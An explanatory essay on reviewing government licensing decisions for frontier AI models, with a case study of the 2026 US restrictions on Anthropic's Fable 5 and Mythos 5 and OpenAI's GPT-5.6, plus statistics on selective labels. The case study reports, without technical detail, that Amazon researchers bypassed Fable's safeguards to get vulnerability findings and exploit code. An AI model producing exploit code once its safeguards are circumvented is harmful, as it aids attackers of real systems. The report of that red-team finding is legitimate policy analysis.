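# Ex post review of government licensing decisions for AI models

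## Licensing decisions, their possible errors and the review loop

Ex post review of government licensing decisions for AI models means examining a government's past decisions to judge whether they were sound and to improve later ones. A licensing decision here is any decision to allow, refuse, delay, attach conditions to or withdraw the release of a model, whether or not the result is called a licence in law. Competition authorities and drug regulators have long studied their own past decisions. Governments have only begun to make comparable decisions about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and have few procedures for checking afterwards whether they chose well.

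A developer can release a model through an interface (an API) while keeping its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, on its own servers. It can also publish the weights for anyone to download. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how US law would treat restrictions on AI, treats both as points where a government could require approval, and adds a third before training starts. The form of release affects whether a decision can be corrected later, because an authority can have an API shut off but cannot recall weights that people have already copied.

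### Formal licences and powers with the same effect

A formal licensing system prohibits products by default. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft designs this way, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does medicines.

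Most of the early proposals to treat AI the same way date from 2023, and Salvador collects them. In April of that year Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told a Senate committee that "we need a licensing regime". Sam Altman of OpenAI told another that his company supported risk assessments before deployment as part of licensing requirements. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that tied a developer's licence to risk management, testing, data governance and incident reporting. Salvador sets out a full procedure modelled on aircraft certification: permission to train above a computing threshold, a list of requirements that regulator and developer draw up during training, an experiment for each requirement, and a document with the legal terms of deployment. The weak point is the list, which is hard to make complete when the risks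 are new; Salvador cites Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell's "An FDA for AI?", also from 2024, on this difficulty. Others rejected licensing outright; the bibliography of *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) includes an essay titled "Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks". Mark and Scher later wrote that a US scheme would need a new statute, and in November 2026 Congress was still weighing several competing safety bills, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

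Governments have meanwhile acquired much of the same control by other means. Salvador argues that a regulator with the power to order recalls is an approval regulator "in all but name", since it also has de facto control over what firms put on the market. That seems right about firms' incentives, but less so about the records the regulator keeps. An approval system produces records on every model, including the harmless ones, because the applicant has to make a case and the regulator has to respond. An authority with only a recall power acts when something alarms it, and may have no records on the models it left alone.

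The European Commission has held a power of this second kind over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model through independent experts and ask for access to the source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may then request that a provider reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These requests are backed by fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The provider can also offer commitments in a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter, which amounts to a conditional approval.

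The Commission's first formal step, on 29 August, was to request information about safety, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Two weeks later, when a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission's spokesman replied that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with actual incidents.

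China regulates generative AI services through filing. Its Interim Measures of July 2023 cover services open to the public, but not research or internal business use. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must go through a security assessment. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* explains that anyone who develops, fine-tunes or independently deploys a model then files the service, while an application that calls a model already on file needs only a registration. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" in which the algorithm is filed with the central Cyberspace Administration and the generative service with its provincial office. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* classes filing under authorisation and licensing, and the James Madison Institute, a free-market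 think tank in the United States, calls the result a veto. According to AppInChina, the regulator had counted 988 filed services and 598 registered applications by 30 June 2026. These figures include only successes, so an outsider cannot work out from them how many services the regulator turned away or how many developers never tried to file.

The United States has no licensing statute for AI, and Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 created only a voluntary review of new models. The executive has instead used export controls. The Commerce Department can require a licence for particular exports by sending a named company an "is informed" letter. On 12 June it applied export controls to two Anthropic models. According to an analysis on Mondaq, this was the first use of such controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded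 that the government had "effectively established a licensing regime".

Sometimes the government can restrict access to a model just by asking. In the same month, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to organisations that the government had vetted, and said that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The episode falls within the definition because the government had a large say in who could use the models, even though nobody issued or refused a licence. Requests are still hard to classify, because they count as licensing decisions rather than friendly advice only if the developer would have expected a penalty for refusing, and outsiders often can't tell whether it would have.

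An authority that has one of these powers and does not use it has also made a decision. Salvador notes that the 1938 US drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to deny a drug, so delay at the agency favoured the applicant. When an authority never intervenes against a model, there is no such deadline to date the decision, and a reviewer may find no reasons to examine.

### False approvals and false refusals

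The simplest case has two possible decisions and two possible states of the world.

| | Release would do serious net harm | Release would not do serious net harm |
|---|---|---|
| Government allows release | False approval | Correct approval |
| Government refuses release | Correct refusal | False refusal |

To place a decision in this table, reviewers have to estimate what would have happened had the decision gone the other way (the counterfactual). Approving a model that helps a few criminals may still be correct, because they might have got the same help elsewhere and because the benefits to everyone else also count. The relevant quantity is marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other available models and tools.

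When a government refuses a license, reviewers usually cannot observe what would have happened if it had granted one. The FDA officer Frances Kelsey rejected the US application for thalidomide, a drug that later proved to cause birth defects. Her refusal was correct, and the evidence for this came mainly from abroad, where most of the victims were. A government whose refusal keeps a model off the market everywhere has no such comparison. It observes outcomes only for the models it licensed, a problem that statisticians call selective labels.

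The two errors also rarely cost the same. Write p for the probability, on the evidence at hand, that release would do serious net harm, A for the cost of a false approval and R for the cost of a false refusal. Allowing the release then carries an expected loss of p × A, and refusing it an expected loss of (1 − p) × R. Refusal is the better choice whenever

p > R / (A + R).

Suppose a false approval is 99 times as bad as a false refusal. The threshold for refusal is then a 1% chance of harm, so a regulator with a hundred applications, each with a 2% chance of being harmful, should refuse them all. About 98 of those refusals will be false, for a loss of about 98 units if each false refusal counts as one. Approving all hundred would result in about two false approvals, for a loss of about 198 units.

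A long list of false refusals does not by itself show that a regulator was too cautious. The list could look the same whether the regulator estimated the risk correctly and weighed the consequences defensibly or got either one badly wrong. A reviewer can tell these cases apart only by looking at the estimates the regulator used at the time. Even then, two honest reviewers who agree on every fact could disagree about the ratio of A to R, because it is partly a political judgement.

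Licensing decisions are seldom a plain yes or no. A delay is a temporary refusal, and it is justified only if something useful happens in the meantime, such as testers learning more about the model or software companies repairing flaws that it could exploit. Otherwise, delaying a harmless model is a false refusal for as long as the delay lasts. Releasing a dangerous model unchanged after a delay is still a false approval.

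A conditional approval is a permission that depends on later evidence or continuing duties and that the authority can withdraw. A reviewer has to compare its terms with lighter and heavier ones as well as with outright refusal. The terms can be too weak for the risk or stricter than the risk warrants. Firms can also breach terms that were right. Salvador warns that a firm might leave out the required safeguards, use a model covertly inside the company, or deploy a different model from the one the regulator approved. Harm that follows such a breach is evidence about enforcement but provides little evidence about whether the terms were well chosen.

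Withdrawal is a new decision about a model already in use, and a regulator can err by withdrawing a model it should have left in use or by failing to withdraw one it should have. A withdrawal does not prove that the original approval was a mistake. When the FAA grounded the Boeing 737-9 MAX in early 2024 until inspections were complete, it was acting on evidence that had not existed when it certified the design. Withdrawing a model will usually be more disruptive than refusing it would have been, because customers have built their work around it, and withdrawal achieves much less once the weights are public.

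### Bad decisions and bad outcomes

For example, the regulator with the 1% threshold allows the release of a new model after its testers examine it thoroughly and put the chance of serious harm at 0.5%. Six months later, an attacker uses the model to bring down a hospital network. The decision was still sound despite the terrible outcome, because about one in 200 such approvals will lead to serious harm if the testers' estimate is right. Approving the model without reading the test report would have been a bad decision even if nothing had gone wrong.

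Outcome review judges a licensing decision by what happened afterwards, while process review judges it by the evidence and reasoning available when the government made it. Neither is enough on its own. A regulator can reason carefully from worthless forecasts, and only outcomes can show that the forecasts were wrong. But where serious harm is rare, years without a disaster are only weak evidence of good judgement, because a regulator that badly underestimates the risk may also go that long without one.

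Process review has its own loophole if "available" evidence means only what the regulator actually looked at, because an office that avoids looking can then never be at fault. The standard must also include evidence the regulator could have obtained in the time it had, such as by ordering a test or calling an outside expert. A checklist cannot replace this standard. If the list of requirements is incomplete, which is the problem Carpenter and Ezell's paper raises, a regulator can tick every item and still approve a dangerous model, and a reviewer using the same list will find nothing wrong.

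In the thalidomide case, the FDA's decision met one of the two standards but not the other. The agency reached the right answer, but Congress concluded in 1962 that the procedure behind such answers was too weak. As Salvador recounts, Congress extended the FDA's time to deny a drug from 60 to 180 days and required clinical trials for effectiveness as well as safety.

### The review loop

A review improves later decisions only as part of a review loop, which has four steps: recording the decision, gathering later evidence, judging the decision in light of that evidence, and changing rules or practice.

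The review loop starts with a decision file that records the evidence, options, reasons and forecasts at the moment of decision. Officials are most likely to leave out the forecasts, which are the most useful part for later review. A reviewer can check a forecast that a rival model with the same abilities will be on sale within four months, or that a particular safeguard will stop nine attacks in ten, but can check almost nothing in a statement like "The model poses unacceptable cyber risks". The file must not be changed afterwards, because people who know how a case ended find the ending obvious and will unintentionally rewrite their reasons to fit it.

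Evidence accumulates unevenly after a licensing decision. After an approval, it can include incident reports, near misses (events that caused no serious harm but could have if something else had gone wrong), and tests that did not exist at the time of release. After a refusal, a reviewer has to rely on indirect evidence of what comparable models did elsewhere and what would-be users went without. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information up to 31 August 2026. It found relatively stable arrangements for risk mitigation and deployment control in five of them, and for incident reporting and the sharing of near misses in six. Around 40% had such arrangements for incident response, an indicator that includes review after an incident. Even this figure overstates countries' capacity to review licensing decisions, because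 a review that starts from an incident will never reach a false refusal.

Reviewers judge from the file and the evidence whether a decision was reasonable at the time and whether it was right, and they keep the two answers separate. A reasonable decision that proved wrong calls for a different remedy from a careless one that happened to be right. Unlike an appeal, which seeks to correct one case for one developer, an ex post review can leave the decision in place and still change how the authority handles the next case.

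The last step is to make the change, and the record in other fields is not encouraging. In 1937 a US drug company cleared a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and by Salvador's account it killed more than 100 people. The law requiring evidence of safety followed a year later. Mark and Scher describe the same pattern in aviation, where the government created the FAA in response to a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Reforms prompted by disasters come late, and they focus on preventing false approvals because the people harmed by a false refusal seldom know it.

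Mark and Scher warn that the procedures US agencies must follow may be too slow for the pace of AI. A new formal rule could take effect after the models that prompted it have gone out of use. Reviews will therefore have to make many of their changes through practices that an authority can alter on its own: which tests it asks for, how long a delay can last before someone must justify it again, and what goes into the next decision file.

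## The US restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A reviewer of those decisions has to reconstruct the record from outside, using letters that reached the press, company posts, anonymous briefings and a congressional hearing in July. These sources establish most of the dates, who made the decisions and which legal provisions they cited. The evidence and reasoning behind the decisions are mostly missing, or come from people with a stake in the outcome.

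| Date in 2026 | Decision | Decision-maker | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence requirement for any foreign person's access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | Export controls |
| 26 June | Exemption for approved organisations, Mythos 5 only | Lutnick | Export controls |
| Late June | Restriction of GPT-5.6 to vetted customers | White House | Request to OpenAI |
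| 30 June | Withdrawal of all controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in return for commitments | Lutnick | Export controls |

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, ten days before the first restriction. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models reach it.

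In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who would get it early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The 30 days would come before the release to those partners, so a public release would usually be later still.

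Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This limits only how agencies may read that section. Another clause preserves their existing legal powers, including export controls.

The length of the access period is one of the few points on which the options are public. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed the government up to 90 days and that some in the industry pushed for 14. A reviewer would want to know what the government expected to learn in 30 days that it could not learn in 14.

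The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order does not define a covered frontier model, and that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short to find the risks.

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework, so developers had none to follow on 12 June. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that, according to several sources, the government had made clear to Anthropic that its next release would be the first test case for the order. If the sources are right, officials expected Anthropic to follow a procedure they had not finished writing.

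### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that block many cybersecurity requests, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners for defensive work. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch.

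*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government of the launch date several times and the government did not object. This is one side's account. If it is accurate, the government allowed the model's release on 9 June and reversed itself three days later, so a reviewer would have to explain both decisions.

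The new evidence came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon called administration officials on Thursday evening, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning, Axios reported. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) states that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

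Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Administration sources told FOX Business that the company brushed off their concerns, and a source close to Anthropic replied that it never refused to fix anything. Both claims could be true, because a company can refuse to withdraw a model and still be willing to repair it. According to Lau and colleagues, chief executive Dario Amodei refused to withdraw the models voluntarily. Nobody has established whether officials offered a repair as an alternative or, if they did, whether they gave Anthropic enough detail to make one.

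The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable. Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before any export or transfer of either model to any foreign person anywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this included foreigners employed by Anthropic itself. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A decision written to restrict foreign access therefore led to a worldwide withdrawal. Commerce probably expected this result if officials had demanded a full withdrawal at 1 p.m.

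Lutnick cited a rule on exports for military-intelligence use by users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, identifies two weaknesses. The rule covers particular countries, but the directive applied to every foreign national, and Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. It is also doubtful whether answering a foreigner's prompt exports anything, since the user never receives the model's weights or source code. The legal technology firm Legion LegalTech made a similar argument in a lawsuit filed on 23 June.

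Lutnick "gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary", according to a Bloomberg report that News Times reprinted as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, gave the fullest official account in July. He told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", as S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's model-testing unit. No interagency review took place. Ordinary licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but a letter of this kind does not need their formal sign-off.

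Kessler's answer leaves the timing unclear. Less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the 90-minute demand, leaving very little time to test the claimed bypass independently. CAISI may have had earlier results on the model's underlying abilities that could have justified concern about any bypass. A dated evaluation would show whether the government had analysed the risk before it acted or was relying on Amazon's work.

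Anthropic complied and objected on the same day. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that applying such a standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

Anthropic supported this claim with its own tests in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June. Three less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities as Fable, and all eight that Anthropic tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, had reproduced the single exploit. The tests measured marginal risk, which is the right quantity, but Anthropic was defending itself and chose the comparisons. The tests also covered only what was in Amazon's report. Officials had made a broader claim to FOX Business that the workaround gave access to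 the full cyber abilities of Mythos. To settle the disagreement, independent testers would have to try the workaround on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and ordinary models cannot.

One outside expert, Luta Security head Katie Moussouris, saw the report. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents and that the researchers had asked the model questions that defenders ordinarily ask. Anthropic had shown her the report, so she was not a reader chosen by both sides.

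### The return of the models

The conditions for re-releasing Anthropic's models changed during the negotiations. Lau and colleagues recount that White House officials first told WIRED they would allow a re-release only if the company guaranteed that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models, a guarantee that security experts doubted anyone could give. Later in June, people familiar with the talks described a looser condition, that the government's security concerns be addressed, according to Fortune (2026).

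On 26 June Lutnick lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5 for roughly 100 organisations on a list attached to his letter, including companies, federal agencies and national laboratories. The change also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the risk that a controlled product reaches people who should not have it, and that he had found the safeguards appropriate. He kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions.

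Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In exchange, Anthropic committed to detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick also relied on an updated evaluation of the diversion risk, according to Cyber Security News (2026), and reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

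The result was a conditional approval, and Lutnick described it in similar terms. He posted that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The conditions are loosely worded. A reviewer could check whether Anthropic reported a known attack, but would struggle to show that it had failed to be proactive.

Anthropic had also trained a new filter that, by the company's figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and a review of the decision's effects should count that as a loss that continued after the models returned. The company added that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is a fair summary, the government's own testers thought highly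 of the safeguards in place when Commerce acted. But this account of CAISI's view comes from the company whose safeguards it tested, so a reviewer would need the original assessment before giving it much weight.

Reports differ on how long the restrictions lasted. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* calls them a "roughly three-week freeze", while S&P Global describes about two and a half weeks of negotiations that ended in a partial reversal. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a small technology site, corrected a brief about an early return that it could not substantiate, noting that Anthropic's status page still listed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as suspended on 22 June. On 27 June, one Axios report described Anthropic's "most powerful models" as partly back online, while another, *Scoop* (2026), described Fable 5's return as still pending.

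According to statements from Commerce and Anthropic, Commerce's controls were in force for 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. Fable 5 was unavailable to all customers for 19 days, from the evening of 12 June until 1 July, because the 26 June letter did not cover it and Anthropic restored access only after the controls ended. The approved organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks at the earliest. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over the wider group of Mythos partners, some of them abroad, although it added a notice the next day that access to both models had been restored. Commerce's reversal on 30 June was legally complete because no licence requirement remained.

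### Customer-by-customer approval of GPT-5.6

In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small set of government-vetted US companies and organisations. According to Lau and colleagues, OpenAI had not planned such a limit but agreed to it in consultation with the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and Office of the National Cyber Director. In a leaked memo, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the arrangement was not the company's preferred method and that he hoped for a more "sustainable" one. The public launch of GPT-5.6 was still on hold when Fable 5 came back on 1 July, but went ahead later that month.

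This decision is harder to reconstruct than the one on Fable because it was a request, which, unlike an export control order, requires no letter, legal citation or signature. Gold reported that the stated reason was the models' advanced capabilities. Two weeks earlier, an administration official had told Axios that no other model was a national security threat, because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. The official also said that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. So the government may have judged that GPT-5.6 reached the bar, or it may have lowered the bar after the trouble with Fable.

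OpenAI's agreement was formally voluntary. But two weeks earlier, Anthropic had refused a request and the government had restricted its models the same day, so OpenAI had good reason to expect a penalty for refusing. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau could restrict a model's spread if its developer ignored the June order's procedure, S&P Global reported.

Justifying the delay itself still requires evidence that testers learned something during those weeks, or that the vetted customers used their early access to fix weaknesses before everyone else got the models.

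### The framework that nobody outside can read

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final. It did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The White House has also withheld the framework itself, although it is not classified (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

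The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and remained so on 13 October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for ex post review because Britain's AI Security Institute was among the testers of Fable 5. If the framework ruled out such sharing, later reviewers would lose a set of independent pre-launch test results.

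Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the rules whether a later model passed through the framework. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, their flagship releases of September, are obvious candidates. A staged release would not prove that either model went through it, since Anthropic had limited an earlier Mythos model to selected partners on its own initiative. Confirmation would have to come from the developer or the government, and a useful statement would give the dates of access and say whether the government asked for any change.

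The administration added a separate accord, which six companies signed on 29 September. It commits them to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) interprets it as a move away from the scrutiny that the June order had set up. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These audits will examine the companies' conduct, but the published milestones do not require the government to document its own decisions.

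### The arguments over speed and secrecy

The case for acting quickly rests on what officials believed on the Friday, which was that a bypass had opened a restricted model's abilities to the general public and that Anthropic was not taking it seriously. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if the company had "moved to fix or pause access, this would have never happened". The model would have stayed available during a long consultation. Fable ran on servers its developer controlled, so withdrawing it would be effective and easy to reverse, whereas nobody could have undone a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid. Officials feared misuse by Chinese and Russian military and intelligence agencies in particular. On 30 June the director of the CIA, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

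Secrecy can be defended on the grounds that a published account of a working bypass would help attackers, and that published benchmarks would let developers tune a model to score just below the threshold. When pressed on whether rules would be better than enforcement by letter, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

Critics came from both parties and from inside the industry. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Kessler's committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies before funding more enforcement. Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's own 2025 AI Action Plan, said the administration's approval requirements "change constantly and are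 always a secret, even to the administration itself". Ball was about to join OpenAI, whose release had just been cut back. Dozens of cybersecurity experts signed a letter urging the government to lift the ban, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts*.

Secrecy also affects competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A large company that has read the rules can plan a launch around them, while a smaller rival may not learn that the rules cover it until an official contacts it.

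Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Most of the dispute is therefore about procedure. The argument for secrecy justifies withholding the details of a bypass, and probably the benchmark questions, but not the standard the government applied, the date it first raised a concern, or what a company must do to get the restrictions on a model lifted. The government can also share confidential evidence with people who have clearance, and members of Congress offered to receive some of it in a classified session.

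Days after the June order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

### What the public record lacks

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June, set out in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for answers by 26 June. The leaked letter and Kessler's testimony have since answered two of them, on the legal provisions and the lack of interagency review. Some of the rest may have answers in classified files. The public record still lacks the following:

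- The criteria for restricting a model. Officials referred to a bar set by Mythos, without saying how they measured it or how serious a bypass has to be before a repair is no longer enough. The members of Congress also asked whether Commerce had evaluated all models against the same standard.
- The test results. These include whatever evaluation Kessler had in mind, with its date, and CAISI's own findings on the old and new safeguards. For GPT-5.6 there is not even a disputed demonstration to examine.
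- The options that officials rejected. Commerce might have given Anthropic a few days to block the technique, limited the controls to the countries named in the rule it cited, or switched off only the cybersecurity functions. There is no public sign of whether anyone compared these with a full withdrawal.
- The forecasts. A reviewer would want to know how likely officials thought a serious attack was, how soon they expected rival models to match Mythos, and how much harm they expected the shutdown to do to defenders who were using it.
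- The reasons for the reversal. Between 12 and 30 June Anthropic built a new filter and made its commitments, and Commerce revised its evaluation of the diversion risk. If the filter was decisive, the original concern was a technical flaw that took less than three weeks to repair. If the commitments were decisive, the concern was about Anthropic's cooperation. And if Commerce simply concluded that the risk had been smaller than it first thought, it has learned something about its own judgement that would be useful in the next case.

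## What observed outcomes can reveal about approvals and refusals

A reviewer could not observe what would have happened if Fable 5 had stayed online from 12 to 30 June, even if the Commerce Department published its entire file on the model. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. They have studied it most closely in US bail courts, where judges make enough decisions to allow some ways around it.

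### Selective labels

A judge can learn whether a defendant would come back to court only by releasing that person before trial. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes data on such decisions as selectively labelled. A label is the outcome of a past case, and the judge's decision determines whether a case has one. The released defendants are also not a random sample, since the judge let them go because they looked safe. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues met the same problem when they tested whether an algorithm could make better bail decisions than judges. They had no outcome to score the algorithm against when it would have released someone the judge had jailed.

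Judges also know things that are missing from the data, such as how a defendant behaved in the courtroom. A judge may have jailed one of two defendants with identical records for a good reason that nobody wrote down. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) makes the same point about borrowers, who have private reasons for accepting or declining a loan, and warns that evaluations that ignore such information will be misleading. In the Fable case, the missing information would include whatever officials heard by telephone.

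With conditional approvals, as with bail, two parties' choices determine whether anyone observes an outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains how this happens with bail, where the judge sets an amount and the defendant then pays it or stays in jail. A licensing authority likewise sets terms that a developer can accept or turn down. If the developer accepts and no harm follows, the authority has learned something about the model with its safeguards but very little about the model without them.

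The outcomes of approved models don't show how many refusals were mistaken. Say an authority receives 100 applications, approves 80 and refuses 20. If 4 of the approved models later do serious net harm, the authority has made four false approvals. That result is equally consistent with any harmful share of all applications from 4%, where all 20 refused models were harmless and every refusal was false, to 24%, where all 20 were dangerous and no refusal was false.

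The 5% harm rate of the approved models applies to the refused ones only if the authority chose no better than chance. On that assumption, one of the 20 refusals was correct and 19 were false. Officials who trust their own judgement will instead count nearly all 20 as correct. Only outside evidence can narrow the range. If testers showed that 8 of the refused models added nothing to what rival models already offered, there would be between 8 and 20 false refusals, and the harmful share of all models, approved and refused, would be at most 16%.

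The same data are much more useful for evaluating a stricter policy. Suppose a new test, run on the 80 approved models, flags ten of them, including three of the four harmful ones. If the authority had required models to pass this test, it would have avoided three false approvals but made seven false refusals. This calculation is impossible for a more lenient policy, because its extra approvals would come from the 20 models without outcomes. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes the difficulty to the data coming from the same decision system one wants to improve. An authority that learns only from its own outcomes will therefore find it easier to make a numerical case for tightening its rules than for loosening them, even if it is already too strict.

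### What a clean record shows

Selective labels would matter less if the approved models at least gave a precise estimate of the risk among approvals. When serious harm is rare, they don't. Let p be the chance that an approved model causes a disaster. If the cases are independent, the chance that n approvals in a row cause none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would still occur one time in 20:

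p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Approvals without a disaster | 95% upper bound on the disaster rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

After 20 approvals without a disaster, the evidence is still compatible with a disaster rate of nearly one in seven. The regulator with the 1% threshold would need 299 approvals without a disaster to show at this level of confidence that its approvals met that standard on average, which would take about 30 years at ten frontier releases a year.

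Doctors use a shortcut for the same calculation. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that a complication never seen in n patients may still have a probability as high as 3/n, an approximation they recommend for n above 30. The probability of disaster remains very uncertain even after the first one occurs. One disaster in 20 approvals gives a 95% interval for that probability from about 0.1% to 25%, so a government that rewrites its rules after a single disaster is relying on very little data.

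With so little data, the estimate depends heavily on what the reviewer believed beforehand, which is the subject of Winkler, Smith and Fryback's *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. One official might start with an expected disaster rate of 1%, held about as firmly as if it came from 100 earlier cases, and another with a rate of 10%, held as if it came from only ten. After 20 clean approvals, standard Bayesian updating brings the first official to 0.8% and the second to 3.3%. Their estimates are closer together but are now on opposite sides of the 1% threshold. Most of the disagreement therefore concerns the evidence behind their starting beliefs, such as laboratory tests and experience with older models, and a reviewer should examine that evidence directly.

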